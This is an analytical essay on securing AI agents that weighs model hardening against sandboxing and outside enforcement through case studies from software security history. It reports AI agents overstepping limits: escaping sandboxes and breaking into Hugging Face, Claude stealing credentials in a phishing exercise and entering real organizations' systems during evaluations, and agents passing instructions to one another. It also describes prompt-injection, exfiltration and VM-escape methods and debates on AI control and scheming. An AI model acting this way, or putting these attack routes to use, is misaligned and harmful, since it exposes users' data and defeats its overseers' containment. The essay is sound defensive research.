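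Anthropic then added a sandbox that the operating system enforces. Inside it, Claude can read files and change those in the project folder, but by default it cannot use the network. Because the agent can do most of its work within those limits, permission requests fell by 84%. The sandbox made the product more convenient as well as safer, which few defenses in this history have done.

Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, needed a stricter boundary because its users often can't judge whether a command is dangerous. Anthropic ran it in a virtual machine that can access only a folder the user selects, and kept the user's credentials outside the machine. At first the entire agent ran inside the machine, so the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the part that handles conversation with the user outside the machine and kept running code inside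 it.

The February 2026 phishing exercise shows why limits outside the model matter. Claude stole credentials in 24 of 25 runs, and according to Anthropic, the only defenses that would have worked were ones that kept the credentials out of Claude's reach or blocked the transmission.

Meta's rule would not have helped either. The session had access to private data and could communicate with the outside world, but its input came from a legitimate user, so it had only two of the three properties. Willison's design had the same weakness, as he pointed out at the time. After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's messaging system, and someone noticed that other agents read messages there. The staff added a marker to the conversation to show whether an agent had picked up the prompt.

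In the other incident, an outside researcher showed that an attacker could get files out of Cowork through a destination that Anthropic had approved. Claude has to contact Anthropic's servers to work, so the proxy that controlled its network traffic let those connections through. A hidden instruction in a file made Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. The proxy checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the machine's own credentials.

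Anthropic concludes that approving a destination means approving everything an agent can do there. Every useful permission has this problem to some degree. An agent allowed to send email can send the wrong email, and one allowed to edit a database can damage it.

The standard isolation tools in Anthropic's products, which had faced capable attackers for years, held up, but the proxy Anthropic wrote itself failed. Anthropic concludes that the weakest layer tends to be the one a company builds for itself. Its experience also fits another explanation. A virtual machine only has to keep things apart, whereas a proxy has to let good requests through and block bad ones, so a proxy is harder for anyone to build. In Chromium, too, most of the serious bugs in the browser kernel were in code that passed requests to the operating system.

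A flaw in ChatGPT supports the second explanation. ChatGPT displays small web applications inside a sandboxed frame, a standard browser feature. Willison (2026) describes how researchers at Parameter Labs escaped the frame and gained access to other users' accounts. The main page included a mathematics library that accepted messages from any frame, and the researchers used it to put their own content on the page without having to break the browser's sandbox. OpenAI has fixed the flaw.

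When a check runs matters as well as where it runs. Researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code processed material from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. Later checks made no difference, because complete mediation has to begin with the first thing a program reads.

Some of the better designs let an agent use a secret without having access to it. Willison describes a sandbox from the software company Deno in which an agent's code receives only a placeholder for a password or key. A proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real one, and only in requests to the service it belongs to. As in OpenSSH, a compromised process can still request operations that use the key while it runs, but it cannot copy the key.

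Isolation hinders defenders too. Companies that tried Cowork complained that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records of that activity, but not watch it live.

### Treating the model as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* generalizes from practices like these. It argues that developers should treat the model in an agent as an operating system treats a program, without assuming that it is well behaved. They should write down what the agent may do and have software outside the model enforce those limits. The enforcement should work whether a bad request comes from an attacker, a mistake or the model's own goals.

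The paper supports training models to resist attack but argues that security should never depend on it alone. Instructions in ordinary language are ambiguous, so a model may misjudge what the user has authorized. A model may also behave differently when an attacker changes its input slightly. A reference monitor avoids both problems by checking each action against an explicit rule, provided the rule expresses what people intended.

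As evidence, the paper identifies which established security principles were violated in each of eleven attacks on real products. In one, a document or website planted false entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory, after which the app sent the user's later conversations to the attacker. The app had saved text from an untrusted source in memory that it treated as trusted, and it could contact any server. In another, Claude Code sent out secrets through a network command that its developers had exempted from approval because it seemed harmless.

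All eleven attacks involved information going somewhere it shouldn't have. In six, the agent had more access than its task required. Three got past a check that did not cover every route, two tampered with something the system trusted, and two exploited users. These counts are approximate because the paper's table and text are inconsistent in places. For example, excessive access is listed as a cause of the ChatGPT attack in the text but not in the table.

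The analysis shows that familiar principles describe these failures well. It is weaker evidence that applying the principles would have prevented them without unreasonable drawbacks, since the researchers already knew how each attack worked. They concede that the obvious defense against several of the attacks would limit what the agent can do or require constant approvals. The sample is also narrow, because the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported ten of the eleven attacks. He also coauthored Christodorescu and colleagues' earlier analysis of the same set. In none of the eleven did an agent cause harm without an attacker.

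The paper also gives reasons for explicit policies that do not depend on the eleven attacks. People can read a policy and explain why the monitor refused a request. They can check the policy and the monitor against a specification, which goes further than testing them on known attacks. If they later permit fewer actions and change nothing else, everything forbidden before stays forbidden. Retraining a model to resist a new attack does not guarantee that it will still resist old ones.

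### Writing the policy

Deciding what the policy should allow is hard because an agent's tasks aren't known in advance. An Android app's developer knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs, but an agent may get a new task with every message. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to post a comment on one issue in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent should be able only to open that issue and write in the comment box.

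Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent now needs different permissions, but its context already contains text strangers wrote on the page. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose its record of what it had done. The issue may also depend on another one, in which case a good assistant would read both. But an attacker's instruction to open another page looks much like a real dependency. Whether the agent should follow such a suggestion depends on who wrote it and how far it departs from the user's request.

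A policy also has to apply at a level where its rules make sense. A rule about clicks and keystrokes can't express "do not change anything else in GitLab". One research system, ceLLMate, checks the messages that the browser sends to websites, because those show what the clicks accomplish. Rules about commands can also miss what the commands do. Willison describes an attack on an agent from the data company Snowflake. The agent ran certain commands without approval because they only display files, and an attacker hid a more dangerous command inside one of them. Willison distrusts all lists of approved commands and prefers to assume that an agent might do anything the operating system lets it do.

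A language model can write a policy for each task. This makes the policy flexible, but it puts a model back in the trusted computing base. *CapLite* tested defenses on small models, comparing its own system, which does not rely on model-written rules, with three that do. Those three completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks under attack than CapLite, but 214, 435 and 676 attacks got through them, and none got through CapLite. CapLite's developers made this comparison, so it may favor their design.

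Tracking where data came from is difficult when a model combines several sources, because nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced which part of the answer. The safe assumption is that all of them influenced all of it. After a few steps, almost everything is labeled "untrusted", and the monitor has to either block most of the agent's work or keep asking the user. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that people have to write and maintain its policies and that frequent approval requests wear them out. The 93% approval rate among Claude Code's users points to the same problem.

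### Can a capable agent be confined?

Everything so far assumes that the boundary holds. The main objection to the systems position is that a sufficiently capable agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their confinement and broke into Hugging Face's systems, which strengthened this concern.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that this confinement did not follow the principles the paper recommends. The restrictions covered direct connections to the internet but not every indirect one, and runs that should have been separate could influence each other. On this view, OpenAI built the boundary badly, so the incident does not show that boundaries are futile.

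Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, similarly believed a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same thing with suitable tools. He thought people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI had better sandboxes. If he is right, the incident is weak evidence about the limits of containment against very capable models.

However, this reply is hard to disprove with incidents, because after any escape an expert can probably find a principle that the designers violated. A better test is whether competent people who try to follow the principles can build a boundary that lasts. The paper admits that this is difficult, especially when the boundary depends on large, general-purpose services.

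Competent people also make simpler mistakes. After the OpenAI incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an evaluation partner, Claude did have internet access, so it did not have to break through a barrier to get online. It treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise and used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, to get into them.

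In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer, assesses other people's arguments in the dispute. He criticizes OpenAI's response to unauthorized activity that staff saw in late May but did nothing about until early July, when the agents' traffic crashed a server. Staff then rebuilt the server without fixing a flaw that had been public for weeks. Green suspects that the known incidents may be only a small part of what has happened. A sandbox gives people time to notice an attempted escape, but this helps only if they act.

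In a passage that Willison quotes, Green is more concerned about agents that influence each other. Agents in separate sandboxes had left instructions for one another in shared storage, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Personal assistants similarly share email, chat messages and documents. If an injection can take over one assistant and make it pass the injection on, it can spread like a worm. OpenAI has shown that models will pass on such self-replicating instructions, but Green knew of no case outside a test. Confining each agent separately would not stop this, because each message travels through a channel the agent is allowed to use.

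The strongest recent evidence about the barriers themselves comes from virtual machines. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes that this approach "won't work." His post quotes an article from the security company Trail of Bits, which tested whether OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber could break out of an ordinary virtual machine. The article's author had expected the model to succeed but was struck by how often and in what ways it did. Ordinary virtual machines simulate a whole computer, including features such as a display, and each feature adds code that an agent can attack.

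The verdict applies to ordinary virtual machines. According to a passage from the same article, quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post, the model also attacked Firecracker, a virtual machine designed to expose as little code to attack as possible. It froze the computer by exploiting flaws in Linux but did not escape. The article's author thought it might have escaped with more time. The result fits the Air Force panel's 1972 advice to keep the trusted part small enough to test completely, though one failed attempt by one model gives little assurance about the next one.

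Besides a better virtual machine, Trail of Bits recommends that developers give agents fewer privileges and features, monitor them while they work, limit how long they can run, and start each task in a clean environment. A time limit is the simplest form of friction, and it is useful here because the defender can set it directly, unlike the difficulty of writing an exploit.

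## What the history predicts, and where the comparison fails

Some security engineers applied their experience to AI before agents were in common use. In June 2022 elspood, who had attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, published *Security Mindset* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. One of the post's examples is an organization whose website elspood tested every year and always found vulnerable to cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker's script run in other visitors' browsers as if it were part of the page. Each time the organization extended its filter to block the latest attack, elspood found another that the filter missed. The correct fix was to encode visitors' input so that browsers would display it instead of running it.

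elspood thinks such filters are useless as defenses, but the industry needed many examples of the failures behind them before it understood what a real fix looked like. AI developers may not get as many examples. elspood expects the first real failure of a very powerful system to have a high chance of killing everyone.

elspood later tried to eliminate whole classes of vulnerability and found solutions that worked at scale for only about 80% of those in web applications. Most of these solutions made it impossible for a developer to introduce the bug at all. Buffer overflows, for example, disappeared from web applications when programmers lost direct access to memory. elspood doubted that AI researchers would accept similar restrictions.

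The post was also pessimistic about formal proof. But in a comment thread titled *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, elspood conceded that people could prove many, perhaps all, of the security properties they want from software. Claude's 2026 proofs for 123 libraries support this, at least for ordinary software.

In January 2025 Williams-King and colleagues, who include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, compared the two fields more systematically. They drew six lessons:

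- A defender cannot win an arms race when code and data have no clear boundary, and a model's instructions and input have none.
- A defender cannot keep up if new attacks cost much less than new defenses. Jailbreaks are so cheap that bloggers maintain lists of them.
- Security added late leaves gaps. Developers usually add safety training after a model has learned everything else.
- Participants with their own goals will game a shared system. Network operators can capture internet traffic by announcing false routes, and a model can earn its reward without doing the task.
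- A hostile program can behave well during a test. Malware often checks whether it is running in a virtual machine.
- If a failure would be catastrophic, developers need formal methods.

They also predicted that attackers would keep winning until someone created more principled defenses, and that people would struggle to keep control of models and to reward them for the right things. The first prediction has so far held for prompt injection, but less well for jailbreaks that could help someone build weapons, where skilled attackers have needed days. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face while working on test tasks fit the second prediction, but it is so broad that almost any outcome would have fit.

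Williams-King and colleagues also overstate the history when they write that no effective defense for memory-unsafe code has withstood further scrutiny from attackers. Attackers have gotten past every common mitigation, but they now often need several bugs where one used to be enough.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, objected to a different comparison, between prompt injection and SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type part of a command and read or change the whole database. Programmers solved this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

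David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it encourages people to expect a similar fix for prompt injection, and there may never be one. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into misusing its privileges. They can usually fix such a program, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable". A language model may be a bad choice for a system in which the remaining risk is unacceptable.

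### The argument and its premises

These writers emphasize different parts of the history. Together with the software record, their arguments suggest four premises:

1. Fixing flaws one at a time and adding friction made attacks more expensive but did not end them.
2. Classes of bug ended where something enforced the missing property by construction.
3. Confinement limited the damage under certain conditions.
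4. AI systems are like software in the respects that produced these results.

If all four are true, training will make attacks on models rarer without ending them, and limits outside the model will largely determine how much harm the successful attacks do.

The premise about individual fixes is true of large programs that people keep changing, but some small or very expensive programs came close to being exceptions. For ten years, nobody claimed the reward Bernstein offered for finding a security hole in qmail. Williams-King and colleagues mention a 400,000-line NASA application with about four bugs, where average code of that length would have 6,000 to 20,000. NASA spent about $30 million a year on it. AI could make such careful work much cheaper. But a language model is enormous and its developers replace it often, so it is more like a browser than qmail.

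The premise about construction rests on bugs that someone could define exactly, which excludes logic bugs, so the history gives little indication of what would end a failure that nobody can define. Construction also works only when people adopt it. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when few of the websites that relied on SQL were protected. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults.

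Confinement worked when designers knew what a program needed, limited its communication with the outside and left little inside worth stealing. The comparison with AI assumes these conditions, and many agents do not meet them.

All of this evidence comes from a few cases, mainly operating systems, browsers and websites. That is enough to make the pattern plausible for AI, but not enough to estimate its probability. The weakest of the four premises is that AI systems are similar enough to these software systems.

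### What model hardening resembles

Hardening is best understood as a mitigation that makes attacks less likely to work, including some that no one has tried yet. Retraining does not remove the underlying weakness, because the model still reads instructions and data in a single stream. Address randomization protects programs in a similar way, by making each attempt unlikely to succeed while leaving the bug in place, whereas a patch removes the bug.

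Hardening is more fragile for AI models than for software because every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set by training. An injection that works on one person's assistant has a good chance of working on other people's, so finding one is worth a lot of effort to an attacker. Address randomization gives each machine its own layout, so an attacker who has worked out one machine's layout has to start again on the next. Developers also cannot calculate an attacker's odds against a model the way they can calculate the odds of guessing a randomized address from its number of random bits.

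The choice of precedent changes the prediction:

| If hardening works like | Attackers who search harder will | Developers who keep retraining will |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | Find fewer new attacks as the supply runs down | Make slow but lasting progress, as in OpenBSD |
| Address randomization | Succeed more often the more they try | Lengthen the odds without ending the attacks |
| A memory-safe language | Get nowhere | Have no more attacks of that kind to train against |

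For prompt injection, the evidence fits address randomization best, since attackers succeed far more often when they can make more attempts.

The best evidence for the patching view comes from Anthropic's classifiers for weapons-related questions. Attackers took much longer to find a universal jailbreak in the newer version, so easy attacks may have been running out. But they found only one, which is weak evidence of a trend. The classifiers also have a narrower task than an agent that has to resist every possible unwanted instruction.

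### No specification and no safe language

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, Nicholas Carlini warned that they lack a defined correct answer to aim for, which researchers working on image classifiers have. Nobody can write a mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise, so researchers cannot search systematically for failures.

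Even with an exact goal, researchers had trouble testing their own defenses. Carlini described a defense for image networks presented at a top security conference that year. Its designers' own attack had made the network more accurate. He changed one character of code to reverse the attack's direction, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%. He thought he could evaluate any defense for images in two days, but that nobody could do so for a language model. Text might be easier to defend than images because it offers an attacker fewer possible changes. But Carlini's main worry was that people would not know whether their defenses worked.

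Models also lack an equivalent of a memory-safe language. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that ordinary language models cannot have one without a change of architecture. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "write" gets the same numbers whether it comes from the developer or a stranger's email. Suppose an ideal detector has to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text is trusted, and both kinds are equally common. Its lowest possible error rate is

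½ (1 − *D*),

where *D* measures how different the numbers for trusted and untrusted text are, from 0 if they follow the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. With *D* at 0.98, for example, the detector is wrong 1% of the time. The error reaches zero only if the two kinds of text never produce the same numbers.

Pant and colleagues' result limits what can be guaranteed, but it doesn't show that attacks must succeed often. An error rate of one in a billion would be consistent with it. The overlap is obvious in a model's first layer. Later layers combine each word with its position and context, and Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains there.

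They exclude designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave decisions about tools to software outside the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists similar ideas, such as blocks of text that a model could read but not obey, as research directions.

Safe languages existed for about twenty years before one suited operating systems, so the lack of an equivalent for AI in 2026 does not prove there will never be one. Developers can also specify many actions exactly, even if they cannot specify "harmful". For example, they can write a rule that an agent may send email only to listed addresses.

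But separating instructions from data would not do as much for an agent as for a database. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, an agent often has to follow instructions it finds, such as a web page's explanation of how to use a service. False data, such as a wrong payment address, can also mislead an agent that obeys none of the text it reads. This makes the outlook for AI worse than the software history suggests, because the approach that worked best against memory corruption may be unavailable.

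### Providers that can watch and update

When Microsoft patched Windows in 2003, it had to wait for millions of people to install the fix. A company that runs its model on its own servers can update it for every user at once. It can also watch for attacks and ban the accounts responsible. David C recommends looking for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several tries before an attack works.

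This could make friction much more effective. If each attempt has a 0.06% chance of success, stopping an attacker after ten independent attempts instead of a thousand cuts the chance that any succeeds from about 45% to 0.6%. A model that would eventually fail can therefore still give a locked-down service considerable protection.

The advantage is smaller for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the account usually belongs to the victim, so banning it doesn't stop the attacker. An attacker can also practice on a different account or on a model with public weights, which nobody can withdraw. Rapid updates help only if the developer knows what to change. OpenAI could update ChatGPT at any time, yet "Ignore all previous instructions" kept working on its leading models for 22 months.

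Monitoring also has to be running to catch an attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to the evaluations involved. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had improved that system with hindsight from the incident, so a monitor built beforehand might have done worse.

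Browsers with automatic updates already had part of this advantage, and so did websites. AI providers have more of it than most software companies did, which is a good reason to expect fewer successful attacks than the history of Windows suggests.

### Harm that consists of text

A reference monitor can stop an AI agent from sending a file, but a chatbot that explains how to make a nerve agent does the harm by answering. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* limits its position to actions and excludes the prevention of deception or false statements by models.

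One could treat a classifier that checks answers as a kind of reference monitor, since it sits outside the main model and can block its output. But it has to classify answers by their meaning, and it is the same kind of learned system as the model it protects. Its independence helps only to the extent that tricks that work on the main model fail on the classifier.

Companies can still restrict who uses a model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Mythos Preview because of the damage it could do, although it expected broader release of similar models once defenders had prepared. Restricting access is a kind of containment, but it doesn't protect anyone from the customers who have access.

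The history of sandboxes therefore offers little guidance on harmful answers. Developers have to rely mainly on training, classifiers and access controls to prevent them, and the relevant precedent is the record of mitigations that added friction for attackers. Containment cannot prevent harmful answers, so the comparison gives no reason to reduce that work in favor of it.

### Access that keeps changing

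OpenSSH's developers could list everything a login required. It is harder to make such a list for an AI personal assistant, which may have to book a flight one minute and edit a spreadsheet the next.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) studies OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and three similar agents. Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are mostly written descriptions of how to do a task. The same skill can lead the agent to use different tools and take different actions depending on the model, the task and whatever else the agent has read, so even a careful user cannot derive a precise list of permissions from it.

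All four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same context. They also enforced limits on file access with the same privileges as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could bypass the limits. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities. Pirch and colleagues think established techniques from operating systems would fix many of these problems, though some of the agents' abilities are insecure by design.

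General-purpose assistants need access that nobody can list in advance, as did the plug-ins that Chromium had to run outside its sandbox. Confinement will therefore probably protect assistants less well than it protected OpenSSH, at least until their work is divided into narrower tasks.

David C quotes a simple rule that would help with some of this. When a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to what that person would be allowed. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the user's accounts, because the stranger has none. The rule is easy to apply when the assistant is summarizing an email, but an assistant that has to answer the email using the user's calendar needs an exception.

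### Programs that look for a way out

OpenAI's agents tried to escape from their sandbox, which a word processor does not do. Meta and Anthropic have both said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

This has a precedent, since browser sandboxes always had to withstand a renderer that a skilled attacker already controlled. But the search can now start without an attacker and continue on many machines at once. The agents in the OpenAI incident were especially persistent. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a set of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved.

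Hardening can make a model less likely to attack its sandbox, which has no real precedent in software because defenders couldn't train malware. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Some of the agents in the original incident had refused to join the others. A boundary can last longer if agents rarely attack it, although a rate measured in one kind of evaluation may not hold in others.

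The security comparison is weakest when nobody is attacking. An attacker who finds a rare failure will exploit it repeatedly, but the training process isn't designed to find one. Training a model to have good goals therefore need not meet the security standard of a bank's login page. Carlini defended worst-case testing by arguing that if a determined adversary cannot make a model do something, it won't happen by chance either. That is true, but an attack that takes an expert a week to find may never occur by accident. The exception is a model that has already acquired a goal its developers did not intend and has the skill to pursue it, because that model is itself an adversary and the usual security standards apply to it.

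### Robustness that grows with capability

Adding features to a program usually adds bugs. Language models might instead become harder to fool as they become more capable, since a model that understands a situation better should be better at recognizing a trick. The evidence is mixed. In 2022 the more capable models in OpenAI's GPT-3 series were easier to fool, but the best models of 2026 resist ordinary injections far better than those of 2022.

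The history of image classifiers is a reason for caution. Carlini showed that the best accuracy under attack on a standard set of photographs rose steadily until 2020, then barely improved over the next four years. By then researchers had written over 9,000 papers on adversarial examples. Language models could reach a similar plateau, but they differ enough from image classifiers that nobody can assume they will.

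Attackers also benefit from better models. An attacker who makes *n* attempts, each with probability *p* of success, can expect about *np* successes. If training cuts *p* to a tenth, but cheaper computing and better automated attackers allow ten times as many attempts, the expected number of successes is unchanged. If *p* falls faster than *n* rises, hardening will do better than mitigations did in software.

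Anthropic adds that capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, including ways around restrictions that nobody wrote down. Greater capability could therefore reduce the danger from injections while increasing the danger from the model itself. This difference could do more than any other to overturn the forecast, in either direction.

### Predictions to the end of 2028

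The comparison is useful only if it could turn out to be wrong. It supports the five predictions below through the end of 2028, though their thresholds are necessarily somewhat arbitrary.

**Most escapes and leaks from confined agents will pass through the parts that connect them to other systems**, such as proxies, lists of approved destinations and shared services. The failure of Anthropic's proxy is already good evidence for this prediction, and Anthropic expects other companies to see similar failures. The problem extends beyond custom code, since the weak point in OpenAI's case was a third-party product for installing software packages. However, Trail of Bits got a model to break out of ordinary virtual machines, which is evidence against the prediction. The prediction fails if, in any year, flaws in virtual machines or operating system sandboxes account for more than half of the publicly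 documented cases.

**Persistent attackers will still be able to inject any general-purpose model that has no outside protection.** All the results so far support this, including those for models that almost always resist a single attempt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defenses inside the model. The prediction would be wrong if a model followed planted instructions in fewer than 0.1% of scenarios after 10,000 adaptive attempts at each, in a test run independently of its developer.

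**Attackers will gain little from better searches for injections when fixed rules are enforced outside the model.** Successful attacks will mostly exploit what the rules allow. In early evidence, optimized attacks did no better than standard ones against CaMeL, but only a few research groups have tested it. The prediction fails if attackers' success rate keeps rising as they spend more, while the rules stay the same. A bug in the software that enforces the rules could cause this, and AI is getting good at finding such bugs, so the prediction is safest for systems with very little trusted code.

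**No widely used general-purpose model will have an enforced internal boundary between instructions and data.** Building such a boundary was still a research problem in mid-2026, and all four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied mixed instructions with data. The prediction would be refuted by even one widely used general-purpose model that adaptive attackers could not get to treat untrusted text as an instruction. This is the least certain of the five predictions because AI may make the research much faster.

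**Criminals will cause more publicly reported breaches through prompt injection in 2028 than in 2026.** David C warned of a wave of breaches like the one SQL injection caused, since companies are adding language models to most of their applications. So far there is little direct evidence of one. Security researchers, not criminals, found most of the well-known attacks on agents. The nearest thing to a warning is OpenClaw, which Pirch and colleagues report accumulated over 100 catalogued vulnerabilities within about six months of its release. They also report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious skills (add-ons) by February 2026. Malicious skills are not the same as prompt injection, but they show that people are already trying to exploit agents. The prediction is wrong if reported breaches stay flat or fall while the use of agents grows. A likely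 reason would be that providers can watch for attacks and update every copy of a model.

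## What follows for safety research priorities

Almost everyone in this debate would keep both hardening and containment. They disagree about which should get the next researcher or month of engineering, partly because they differ on which harms worry them most.

### Where different groups would put the effort

Systems researchers would work on three unsolved problems that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes. One is separating instructions from data. Researchers still need to define that separation precisely and find out whether a model that provably kept the two separate would be practical to build.

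Another research priority is producing policies that people can verify. Users write requests in ordinary language, but a reference monitor needs a formal policy. Existing systems generally have a language model translate the request into a policy and don't check the result. Ideally, the policy would allow exactly the actions that the request allows, but ordinary language is too ambiguous for anyone to confirm this completely. The paper suggests looking for restricted kinds of policy that people can check fairly reliably, and for translators with a bound on how far the policy can differ from the request.

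The last problem is tracking information through a model. Researchers could estimate each source's influence instead of assuming that every source influenced every answer. For example, they could remove one document and see whether the agent's actions change. They also need safe ways to make exceptions. A signature can show that instructions came from a known software maintainer, but not that they are safe to follow.

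Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, would add traceability and recovery to this agenda. Once a malicious instruction has entered a memory that several agents share, it is hard to work out which message introduced it and harder to undo its effects.

A second group wants models designed for safety from the start. Williams-King and colleagues like proofs because a theorem holds no matter how intelligent the AI is. But the theorems people most want involve things like human intentions, which nobody knows how to formalize. Bengio instead proposes an AI that estimates the probability of harm and acts cautiously when it is unsure.

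Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing this idea under the name Scientist AI, with a commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its core, a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its training data would record most text as a claim that somebody made, so the predictor learns to explain what people write without adopting their goals. Training would never reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers. Separate code would handle any actions, and a guardrail would withhold an answer if giving it seemed sufficiently more dangerous than staying silent.

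Bengio and his colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that very few possible predictors do this and that the training doesn't favor them.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, and the step that labels the training text exists only as a list of requirements. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds that the proof does not by itself cover larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Scientist AI does not yet have a track record like Rust's, which comes from millions of lines of code in use. Adoption could also be slow. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes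 that most safety-by-design approaches either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from how the best models are normally trained.

The predictor might be useful sooner as a guard that screens the actions of other companies' agents. An earlier proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), acknowledged that such a guard might not be enough if the agent hides its goals. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) objects that the guard has to be as intelligent as the agent it watches, and questions why developers who have a trustworthy system that intelligent would use the untrusted one. The earlier proposal partly answers this objection by pointing out that companies may deploy powerful agents even if doing so is unwise.

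Developers that ship products combine approaches. To limit the damage agents can do, Anthropic's engineers have put more effort into containment than into human supervision. When they can't restrict an agent's environment enough, Anthropic relies more on the model's own behavior and on classifiers.

Others think alignment, the work of giving models good goals, has to stay central. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, distinguishes between controlling an AI's options and controlling its motivations. Restricting options is most promising for systems short of superintelligence. A much more intelligent system might find strategies that people could not anticipate or recognize in progress, and blocking those would take superhuman help that developers could trust. Carlsmith therefore expects that a mature science of AI motivation will be necessary by the time anyone builds superintelligence.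 Confined systems of roughly human ability could help develop it.

Wentworth, in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), doubts that this help would be good enough. AI control, which overlaps with containment but also includes monitoring, aims to keep AI systems from causing disasters even if they are working against their developers. In the disaster Wentworth considers typical, a company asks an AI how to align a superintelligence, gets an answer that looks right but isn't, and builds the superintelligence. The AI doesn't escape or sabotage the work, and a sandbox would not help because the AI does only what it has permission to do.

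Buck Shlegeris, one of the main proponents of control, replied that this was a reasonable account of control's limitations but did not convince him that it should get less than, say, 20% of safety research. He did not justify that number in detail. About eight months later, Wentworth said they had found that their real disagreement was about how likely early powerful systems are to scheme and how hard scheming would be to fix, but they had not yet debated it.

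### Ten failures in ten thousand attempts

Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts to hijack an agent, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and each success costs the agent's owner $10,000. The expected number of successes is 10, and the expected loss is

10,000 × 0.001 × $10,000 = $100,000.

Suppose a developer expects ten successful attacks, each causing $10,000 in damage. Better training that cuts the success rate tenfold would leave one expected success, costing $10,000. Tighter permissions that cut the damage per success tenfold would leave ten, costing $1,000 each. The expected loss is $10,000 either way, so a developer who cares only about the average loss should choose whichever is cheaper. Doing both would reduce the expected loss to $1,000.

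The choice changes if a single successful attempt could ruin the company. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is over 99.99% at the original rate, and still about 63% after training has cut the rate tenfold. Permissions that put the ruinous action out of the agent's reach prevent ruin for as long as the enforcement holds, although ten small losses remain. But a tenfold cut in average damage doesn't guarantee this protection, because permissions could achieve it by preventing the common small losses while leaving one route to the ruinous one, which would make the company hardly safer.

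Failures can also share a cause, since every copy of a model has the same weights. In the extreme case, all 10,000 attempts succeed or fail together. The expected number of successes is still 10, but now there is a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of 10,000, which would cost $100 million. Training reduces the chance of that loss to 0.01%, while permissions reduce its size to $10 million. A company that could survive losing $10 million but not $100 million should prefer the permissions. If it could survive neither loss, it should prefer the training.

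Shared causes also weaken combinations of defenses. If 0.1% of attacks get past the model and a second check misses 1% of those, 0.001% succeed. But if whatever fools the model also fools the check, the rate could stay at 0.1%. This is especially worrying when the check is another language model, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites evidence that attackers can optimize a separate attack for each model and use them together. A fixed rule about where data may go is less likely to fail for the same reasons as the model. However, if one proxy enforces that rule for many agents, a flaw in the proxy can expose them all.

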